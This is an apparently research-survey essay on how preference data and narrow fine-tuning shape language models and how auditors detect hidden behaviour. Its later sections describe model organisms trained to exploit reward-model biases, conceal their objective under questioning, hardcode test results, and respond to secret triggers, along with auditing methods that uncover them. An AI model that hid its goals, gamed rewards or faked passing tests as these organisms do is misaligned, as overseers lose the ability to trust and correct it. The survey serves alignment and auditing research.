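In one high-scoring pair, the user asks for an insult to "tobi" in medieval British style. The accepted response calls him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one is "I can't assist with that." The five pairs with the highest scores include a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, a crude comic trading card of a real American football player, and sexual comedy about fictional characters. In each case, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses. The prompts often give detailed instructions on tone and format.

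Xiao and Aranguri describe such pairs as mislabelled, but a grader that gives credit for following instructions would prefer the accepted responses. The medieval insult does everything the user asked and causes little harm, while the refusal does nothing. GPT-4o graded answers to one prompt at a time, without considering what a model might learn from thousands of similar choices. Choosing the rejected response at random also creates such pairs. If one of four answers is a refusal and another gets the highest grade, the refusal becomes the rejected response a third of the time.

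The preferences weren't consistent either. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, though such a critique is no more harmful than the insult to Tobi.

This is a plausible account of why DPO made the model more compliant, and the retraining supports it. It's less clear why the formatting instruction matters. Perhaps the model learned to comply with requests that include detailed instructions, since many of the top-ranked prompts had them. But when the judge also scored how well the responses followed instructions, removing the top-ranked pairs worked about as well as removing those ranked highest for toxicity alone. A better test would remove harmful pairs with formatting instructions in one run and an equal number without them in another.

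The researchers also traced the behaviour to the models that had written the responses. Two InternLM and two Gemma models had the largest shares of their accepted responses among the probe's top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair with a response from any of these four reduced the harmful rate to 2.33%. Doing the same for four models picked by a variant of the probe reduced it to 1.17%. However, each set of four had written about a quarter of all accepted responses, and the researchers ran no control that removed as much data at random.

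### What annotators reward

Xiao and Aranguri started from a known behaviour and searched for its cause. Researchers can also start from the data and ask which properties separate accepted from rejected responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders on seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments.

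They converted each response to a text embedding, a vector from a separate model that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained a small SAE on these differences. Each SAE had 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair of responses. A language model described each feature in words, and they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred when length was held constant.

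| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

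HH-RLHF's annotators penalised compliance with harmful requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Developers who mix such datasets may be training models on contradictory preferences.

Movva and colleagues tested the LMArena finding by retraining. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. When they flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest anti-refusal feature and retrained, the model scored 46.2%, and its other scores stayed about the same. The benchmark alone could have revealed the problem, but they used the feature to find which votes to change.

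The regression finds correlations, so it doesn't show why annotators chose as they did. They may have marked down sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question, as it was in the examples Movva and colleagues read. Dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

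The features also miss part of what annotators respond to. When used to predict the labels, they improved on chance by about two thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model on average, but by only 30% as much on HH-RLHF.

### Predicting what DPO will change

Movva and colleagues' SAEs describe texts independently of the model that later trains on them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead used features from the model they were about to train. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's SFT data, trained an SAE on the resulting model's activations, and applied the SAE to Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data. They grouped the features into clusters and predicted that DPO would strengthen the clusters more active on accepted responses than on rejected ones.

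The predictions explained 90% of the variance in how the clusters changed between the SFT and DPO models' responses, but only 58% when they were about a particular kind of prompt. The first result is partly to be expected, because DPO is designed to make a model's responses more like the accepted ones, and the test prompts came from the same dataset.

Some clusters contained pairs whose preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and after DPO the model scored lower on safety than before. The data for OLMo 2's successor therefore seems to have a flaw similar to the one in OLMo 2's. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of this work, describes other clusters. After DPO, the model included more links in its answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. It also praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although general tests found no clear increase in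 flattery. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced both behaviours.

### Behaviours that filtering doesn't remove

Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing the training examples ranked as most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusal. They tested seven behaviours, removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by a judge, a probe, activations or gradients. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 base model with small adapters on 25,000 examples, using SFT instead of preference training.

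Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any chat training would elicit them.

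Distractor-triggered compliance is a change in refusal, the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out. Xiao and Aranguri found other changes after DPO, including about six times as much bold formatting and longer replies to greetings, but they retrained only to reduce harmful compliance. Style, like refusal, may be easier to correct by editing preference data than by editing SFT data, since Bhalla and colleagues brought several formatting habits back towards their pre-DPO levels by excluding the relevant tokens from training.

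### Whether reading the data would have been enough

A person could notice that a dataset rewards insults over refusals by reading it, without looking at activations, but at 30 seconds per pair, reading all of OLMo 2's preference data would take one person over 3,000 hours. Reading a sample is feasible but can miss rare patterns. Many of the clusters that Bhalla and colleagues found each make up about 0.1% of the data, so someone who read 1,000 random pairs would expect to see one example from a given cluster and would have little reason to think it mattered.

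A language model can instead judge every example in the dataset, and there is good evidence that this works. Removing the 3,000 pairs the judge ranked highest reduced harmful compliance by 54%, compared with 33% for the probe's top 3,000. Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, and 6,000 harmless conversations. When each method chose 6,000 examples to remove, the judge found 97% of the bad ones and the probe found 76%. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 18.7% to zero with the judge and to 2.7% with the probe. A judge is probably the better choice for a developer who already knows what to look for and can pay a few hundred dollars.

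A judge is harder to instruct when nobody knows what is wrong. SAE features can help because they can turn up patterns that nobody would have put in the instructions. One cluster in Dolci, for example, consists of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. But features measure how the responses differ, and what DPO will learn from the difference is still a prediction. Goodfire therefore claims too much when it argues that interpretability can measure what training will teach, while a language model reading the data has to guess. Goodfire sells a tool for this purpose.

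Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without specifying them in advance, by clustering the similarities between random test prompts and random preference pairs. One cluster contained harmful requests that only the DPO model answered. However, according to Goodfire, the researchers first noticed distractor-triggered compliance because many requests in a public set of conversations had the same unusual format. They don't claim that clustering alone would have found it again.

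Movva and colleagues compared their SAEs with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes the principles behind a set of preferences. Across five datasets, 43 of the SAEs' 50 leading features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 proposed principles. The principles also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. But Movva and colleagues mention another prompting method that found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety, so language models can discover such problems by reading. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* likewise reports that SAEs recover more interpretable features than the alternatives it tested. Its preferences came from language models acting as judges, as GPT-4o did for OLMo 2.

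These comparisons don't show whether the activations have to come from the model being trained. Xiao and Aranguri could test this by ranking the same pairs with an unrelated model's text embeddings and then retraining. If harmful compliance fell by as much, the SFT model's activations would be only a convenient way to represent the text.

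## What narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations

Xiao and Aranguri could trace an unwanted behaviour to its cause because OLMo 2's preference data is public. Most developers keep their training data private, so an outsider can at best compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such a comparison often reveals what the training data was about if all of it concerned one narrow subject. The training shifts the model's activations in nearly the same way on every text, including text unrelated to that subject. The researchers suspect that this shift is a form of overfitting, and that broad training, such as most preference training, doesn't produce it.

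### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), doesn't use the fine-tuning data. The researchers run the original and the tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they average the difference over all $N$ samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big).$$

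Averaging the activation differences over many texts keeps what fine-tuning changed in the same way on every text, while most of the rest cancels out. Suppose the difference on each text is the sum of a constant part of length 1 and a part of length 10 that points in a random direction each time. On a single text, the random part hides the constant one. Over 10,000 texts, the random parts average out to a length of about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, a tenth of the constant part's length.

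To turn this vector into words, the researchers use an existing technique called Patchscope. They give the tuned model a prompt that repeats a few tokens in a fixed pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, they replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ and look at which tokens the model predicts next. Because of the repetition in the prompt, the model tends to predict tokens for whatever the inserted vector represents. In these experiments, Patchscope gave more relevant tokens than the logit lens, which converts a vector directly into tokens without first passing it through the model's remaining layers.

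The tokens in the prompt affected the results, so the researchers used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three. A language model then chose, from 30 possible multiples of the vector, the one that gave the most coherent set of words. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning subject. For a model trained to love cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Choosing for coherence could make even a meaningless vector look meaningful, but far fewer tokens related to the subject when the researchers used either model's average activations instead of the difference.

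The researchers also steered the tuned model by adding the vector to its activations at every position while it answered ordinary prompts. They made the steering as strong as they could while keeping the answers coherent. When they asked the model tuned to favor cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee". Another model, trained on risky financial advice, responded to the same request by promoting high-growth stocks.

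### Identifying the training objective of 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, built from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

| Kind of model organism | Number | Fine-tuning data | Resulting property |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that repeat a false claim | Belief in the claim, for example that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they in fact rejected |
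| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports | Harmful behaviour on other subjects too |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Sequences of numbers | A preference for cats |
| Taboo game | 6 | Games about a secret word | Hints about the word without saying it |

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It received the tokens from Patchscope and the logit lens, and steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts, but no hint about the subject. It could also send a few more prompts to both models. A black-box agent received only the unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more prompts. Another language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, while a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

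| Agent | Additional prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the general subject for all but three models when given activation differences and five prompts. The advantage remained when the researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other graders.

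The claim in the paper's abstract that the method is over 30 times better at identifying specific details is much less certain. This ratio compares 30% with 1%, and 1% is less than one model out of 33. The 1% presumably comes from one or two successes among the repeated runs, so a few more would have reduced the ratio considerably.

The black-box agents did very well on the taboo models, whose responses plainly show that they are playing a game. A person who already suspected the Kansas claim could also ask the model how the vote went. The activation differences are most useful when a tester doesn't know what to ask about.

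In another experiment, the researchers compared the tuned models with pretrained base models instead of the chat models from which fine-tuning had started, so the difference also included all of the developers' post-training. The relevant tokens were less prominent, but the agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. Fine-tuning on the narrow documents had evidently left a clearer constant trace than the much broader post-training before it.

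### Evidence for overfitting

If every document in the fine-tuning data is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making words about cakes more likely everywhere. The data contains no other subjects on which this would raise the loss. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the shift along $\bar\delta$ while the tuned model read a text. With $u = \bar\delta / \|\bar\delta\|$, they replaced each activation with

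$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} + \big[(h^{\text{orig}} - h^{\text{tuned}})\cdot u\big]\,u.$$

This restores the tuned activation's original value along $u$ and leaves the rest of the tuned activation unchanged. For example, if $u$ is (1, 0), the tuned activation is (5, 2) and the original is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2).

The intervention made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting pretraining text. This improvement is good evidence of overfitting, because removing the direction would not help on unrelated text if the models used it only when the fine-tuning subject came up. Gemma became slightly worse at predicting pretraining text, but this result is hard to interpret because replacing its activations along comparison directions also disrupted the model.

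The researchers then trained new false-fact models on the same 40,000 documents mixed with unrelated pretraining text. Adding only 4,000 unrelated texts made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, adding the first 4,000 also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain its weaker trace. Mixing in unrelated text reduced learning much less in Qwen and Gemma, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen even with 80,000 unrelated texts.

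Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible when training a model organism, as long as it still acquires the intended property. They caution that this may not remove every artefact of narrow training. Such artefacts affect any test of detection methods on these models, including audits by human teams, because a method may succeed by detecting a trace that a realistically trained model wouldn't have.

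### Why preference training may leave weaker traces

Preference data usually covers many subjects. OLMo 2's pairs, for example, include mathematics, insults and requests for advice, so no single subject would lower the loss on all of them. Minder and colleagues report that broad fine-tuning in the style of chat tuning left minimal or no detectable traces. They also examined vision-language models adapted to a particular domain, a less extreme kind of narrow training, and found traces that were weaker than in the model organisms but still partly detectable.

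Chat tuning may still change a lot inside a model. The same group's crosscoder study found many chat-specific features in Gemma, but these features respond to particular kinds of request or to the template tokens around a message, neither of which appears in the first few tokens of a web page. Raina and colleagues found a nearly constant shift after DPO, but they measured it at the last layer and on prompts from conversations. The shift might be much smaller on ordinary web text, or it might not correspond to any recognisable words.

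The DPO loss gives another reason to expect weaker traces, even from narrow data. Suppose every pair in a preference dataset is about cakes, and a constant shift in the activations raises the log-probability of every answer by 3. In supervised fine-tuning, this lowers the loss on each answer by 3. In DPO, both log-ratios rise by 3, and the increase cancels:

$$\beta\,\big[(s(y_w) + 3) - (s(y_l) + 3)\big] = \beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big].$$

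The DPO loss therefore rewards a model for shifting towards whatever consistently separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, such as length or tone, but not for representing a subject that both answers share. If the overfitting explanation is right, activation differences after DPO should reveal the contrast between preferred and rejected answers more than the subject of the data.

Lee and colleagues' toxicity pairs would be a good test, because the rejected texts differ from the preferred ones in a consistent way. Patchscope might give words related to toxicity, or to whatever replaced it, even though the Wikipedia prompts cover many subjects. Minder and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

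### Finding differences that depend on the text

Averaging over thousands of texts discards changes that appear only on some of them. A crosscoder can represent these as features, but the standard version tends to miss small changes because shared concepts take up most of its dictionary.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}$:

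$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|\Delta - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{orig}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2.$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the features not reserved for shared concepts, and the two matrices contain those features' directions in each model. As in a difference SAE, concepts that are equally strong in both models cancel out of $\Delta$, so only changes contribute to this loss. The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude them from the difference loss. They also limit the number of active features separately for each group, so a shared feature can't take the place of a new one.

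They also changed the training text. The original model answered 100,000 general prompts and the tuned model answered another 100,000, and both models then processed all the answers. The crosscoder could therefore learn from text that showed the tuned model's new behaviour, even if nobody knew what that behaviour was.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms: two with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, one taboo model and one cat-loving model. For each, they examined the three non-shared features with the greatest relative strength in the tuned model. They counted the method as successful if steering with a feature affected the trained behaviour and the texts that activated it most were related to the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The strongest sparse-dictionary baseline, a crosscoder with designated shared features but no difference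 loss, succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders each succeeded on four according to the paper's totals, though the paper elsewhere lists five successes for one of them.

Steering gives causal evidence that some of these features affect the model's behavior. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but agreed after the researchers added the cake feature to its activations. In the models with emergent misalignment, they found a feature that increased harmful advice and another that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice had therefore affected a mechanism related to refusal, and a tester who asked only for medical or financial advice could have missed this.

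The score of ten out of ten includes some weak successes. The cat feature had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it produced affection for animals in general. One of the features for bad medical advice often led to risky financial suggestions instead.

To check that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, the researchers ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. The method's features had almost equal norms in both copies. This is an easy test because the difference between identical models is always zero. A harder test would compare two models trained on the same broad data with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues found that such reruns of DPO can differ from each other nearly as much as from the original model. The researchers who ran the Llama test also report a "false positive" rate of 40% for the strongest baseline, but they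 count the models on which it found nothing useful. Those are misses, so the figure doesn't measure how often the baseline reports a difference that isn't real.

Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL at revealing the training objective of models with false facts or emergent misalignment. Both got perfect grades on the taboo game, and ADL did better on the cat-loving model. But the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions. Kassem and colleagues included each model's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default when they had it, and the grader saw the texts that activated each feature most. If some of those texts came from the fine-tuning data, they could have revealed the training objective. Kassem and colleagues report that their results didn't change qualitatively when they left this data out. Unlike the Delta-Crosscoder grader, the ADL agent could question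 the models.

### Training a model to describe its weight change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, took a different approach. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to have a known property. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies state its property when asked. If $M_i$ is a fine-tuned copy, $A$ the adapter, $q$ the question and $y_i$ the correct answer, training minimises

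$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the adapter's weights to the model's. The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so only the copy's own weights can determine which answer is right. After training, the researchers add the adapter to copies it hasn't encountered before. They call this method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT).

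In the first test, each copy referred to a hidden topic, such as basketball or hip hop, only if the prompt began with a secret code. Without the code, it behaved like the original model. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the true topic.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
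| Asking the copy about its training topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Asking 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Asking 20 questions that start with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| DIT on copies with all weights fine-tuned, without the code | 2.75 | 4.58 |

Without the trigger code, DIT worked about as well as behavioural testing did with the code. A black-box agent that could choose its own questions still did poorly on Qwen3-4B after 100 attempts. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code, even though it hadn't encountered that kind of trigger in training.

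DIT's advantage was smaller when the behaviour wasn't hidden. In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on 100 versions of one news story and tried to recover the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma. Asking the copy to write a news story, then having another language model summarise it, scored 3.65 on Qwen and 4.11 on Gemma.

The adapters also failed badly on kinds of change they weren't trained on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on Qwen's news models, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on Qwen's hidden-topic models. Each adapter had learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of change. The topic adapter would probably still give a topic if it were used on a model with a different kind of change, and that answer would be misleading.

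Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. The researchers suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than finding the behaviour itself. A developer could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning when it appears.

DIT can, in principle, detect differences that a model's outputs don't reveal. In the model $f(x) = abx$, setting $(a, b)$ to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same output for every input. An adapter that adds 0.1 to both parameters changes the product to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 in the first model and 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02 in the second, so their outputs now differ. Someone could train an adapter to recognise the fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built, though the training would need many labelled examples of them.

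The method predicts what changed in a tuned model but doesn't explain how the model produces its behaviour. Researchers would still have to check the prediction by testing the model's behaviour or intervening on its components. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the adapter works mainly by interpreting the changed weights or the activations those weights produce.

### What the experiments say about preference training

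The high success rates in all three studies, including the 91% for ADL, the ten out of ten for Delta-Crosscoder and the DIT scores, come from models that researchers had fine-tuned on examples of the desired output. None of these experiments isolates the effect of RLHF or DPO by comparing a model immediately before and after it. Most of the model organisms started from chat models whose earlier post-training probably included preference training, so both models in each comparison would already have had it.

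The comparison with pretrained base models includes the effects of any preference training the developers used, but doesn't separate them from those of every other training stage and the false documents added afterwards. The most relevant result for preference training is that chat-style tuning left few or no readable traces, but this concerns broad tuning and doesn't isolate preference training either.

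Researchers could test whether DIT also works for preference training by doing thousands of small DPO runs, each with a different known preference. A single adapter might learn to report each copy's preference, such as for short answers or answers without lists. Fine-tuning each copy of Qwen3-4B for the hidden-topic test cost less than two cents, so the DPO runs might be affordable even if each costs several times as much. ADL would be easier to test, because OLMo 2's SFT and DPO checkpoints are already public and researchers would only have to run both on the same 10,000 texts.

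## Auditing a model trained to exploit its reward model

Goel and colleagues could train an adapter to report what a model had learned because they had thousands of other models whose training they knew. An auditor who receives one new model has no such examples and may not know what kind of fault to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic recreated this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Sparse autoencoders helped, as did searching the training data and questioning the model in unusual ways. In a larger test in 2026, methods that don't look inside the model produced the best results.

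### Fifty-two fictitious biases

A language model that pads its answers because its reward model favours length is exploiting a single error. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit such errors as a general policy, producing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would dislike it. They used 52 invented biases. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a later blog post, quotes two of them. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to Python code with camelCase variable names and to numbers with a decimal place, even where the decimal is absurd, as in "August has 31.0 days".

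The model first learned about the biases through additional training on synthetic documents that presented them as established facts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a background story of this kind, in which an Oxford team studies more than 500 reward models from 20 companies and finds that they favour things users don't want, such as chocolate in unsuitable recipes. In the story, reward models also give extremely low scores to answers that blame a flaw in training and score plausible excuses higher, so a model that believes the story has a reason to hide why it adds the chocolate.

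The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases by treating answers that exploited them as better than ordinary answers, even though users don't hold those preferences. They also used adversarial training to teach the model not to reveal its objective when people pressed it to.

The resulting model also exploited biases it had encountered only in documents, so it had evidently learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained to exploit. Preference training may not fully explain this, because Sheshadri and colleagues later found that documents describing a behaviour can be enough to produce it. The finished model reflects the documents, the training to exploit biases and the training in secrecy, and the audit doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

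A user who saw "31.0 days" and an unwanted chocolate recipe would notice two odd habits. But the answers alone wouldn't show that both habits had the same cause, which the teams had to find.

### The blind audit

Four teams audited the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three could examine its weights and training data. The fourth, which could only send it prompts, was the only one to fail. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on comparing models, estimates that the effort took tens of researcher-hours.

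The successful teams used SAEs, analysis of the training data and behavioural attacks. In one of the study's behavioural techniques, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model was trained to withhold certain information when it answers as the assistant, but it may still reveal that information when it writes as someone else.

An auditor using the SAE starts from a suspicious answer, such as the model's claim that August has 31.0 days. The auditor records the model's activations on this answer and uses the SAE to break them down into features. To find out what an unfamiliar feature represents, the auditor looks up the training texts that activate it most strongly. If these are documents about reward model biases, the auditor has a possible explanation for the answer and a list of other biases to test. For example, the auditor could ask for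 Python code to see whether the model also favours camelCase.

Only the step from the answer to the feature requires access to the model's internals. The explanation comes from reading the documents, which an auditor could also find by searching the training data for text about unnecessary decimal places. With the SAE, the auditor doesn't have to guess what to search for. We can't tell from the teams' results how much this helped, because every team that could use SAEs could also search the data.

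Both routes also benefited from the model's unusual training, which included descriptions of the reward model's flaws. A model that learned to exploit a real flaw during RLHF might never have read a description of it. An auditor could then at best trace a feature to preference pairs, such as the accepted insults in OLMo 2's data, and infer the flaw from them.

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which human auditors can't do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommends bottled water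 too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's success. This is more direct evidence that interpretability is useful for auditing than the human audit provides. But the researchers had also used this audit to develop the agent, so the agent's results may not carry over to other models.

### AuditBench and its 56 models

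To compare tools on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The benchmark has four models for each behaviour, two trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it and two on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Before any secrecy training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either SFT on answers with the confession removed or KTO, which also used the original confessions as undesirable examples. KTO, the benchmark's only use of preference training,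 reduced confessions more than SFT did.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
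| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the responses. Without the helper model, the agent often neglected these techniques, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

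The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

| Source of the behaviour | Training in secrecy | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
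| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

These averages make most white-box tools look worse than they were, because they include steering towards honesty, which did badly throughout. On the document-trained models with SFT, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat. If it did as badly on the KTO models as it did overall, the other four were only a point or so worse than chat there, and honesty steering probably caused most of the shortfall.

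Steering towards honesty failed because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Petri, a black-box tool that supplies ready-made test conversations, also distracted the agent and lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%.

The black-box tools also helped little on the KTO models trained on conversations, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. On the KTO models trained on documents, text completion with a helper still succeeded 82.6% of the time. Preference training against confession removed the average advantage that white-box tools had on the easiest models, but it didn't defeat every method.

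### Evidence that the agent couldn't use

SAEs helped most visibly with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT. With SAEs, it succeeded in 8 runs, where the list included features for AI governance and regulation that led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion using a helper model.

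Another model hardcodes the expected results of programming tests and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool supplies relevant evidence but doesn't help the investigator reach the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same features.

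The benchmark also prevented the agent from following the route described above from a suspicious answer to a training document. Its SAE tool returned a fixed list of features from 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use it to examine a suspicious answer. The agent had no access to the training data or the original model, so it couldn't compare activations before and after training, which often reveals the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Goodfire had trained the SAEs on the original Llama, so their dictionaries might lack features for what the later training added. AuditBench is good evidence that adding a list of SAE features to a chat agent achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what a skilled team could do with full access.

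Success rates don't measure false alarms either, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a blind test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

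### Keeping the largest part of a weight change

AuditBench's white-box tools examine only the tuned model. An auditor who also has the original can calculate exactly how training changed each weight matrix. At a 2026 ICML workshop, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues presented a way to use this difference in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight change as a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size:

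$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each term responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$. SVD rank truncation keeps only the first term for each matrix and adds the result to the original model. The auditor then asks the edited model about its unusual traits.

The stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, measures how much of the change the first term contains. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 1.1, and the first term accounts for 91% of the squared size of the change. The blog post examines an AuditBench adapter in which most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

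Truncating the model could expose the hidden behaviour if the largest term contains that behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training to conceal it. When asked to confess in one example, the full model made a bland remark about hedging. The truncated version said that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, which was close to its actual bias towards Anthropic researchers.

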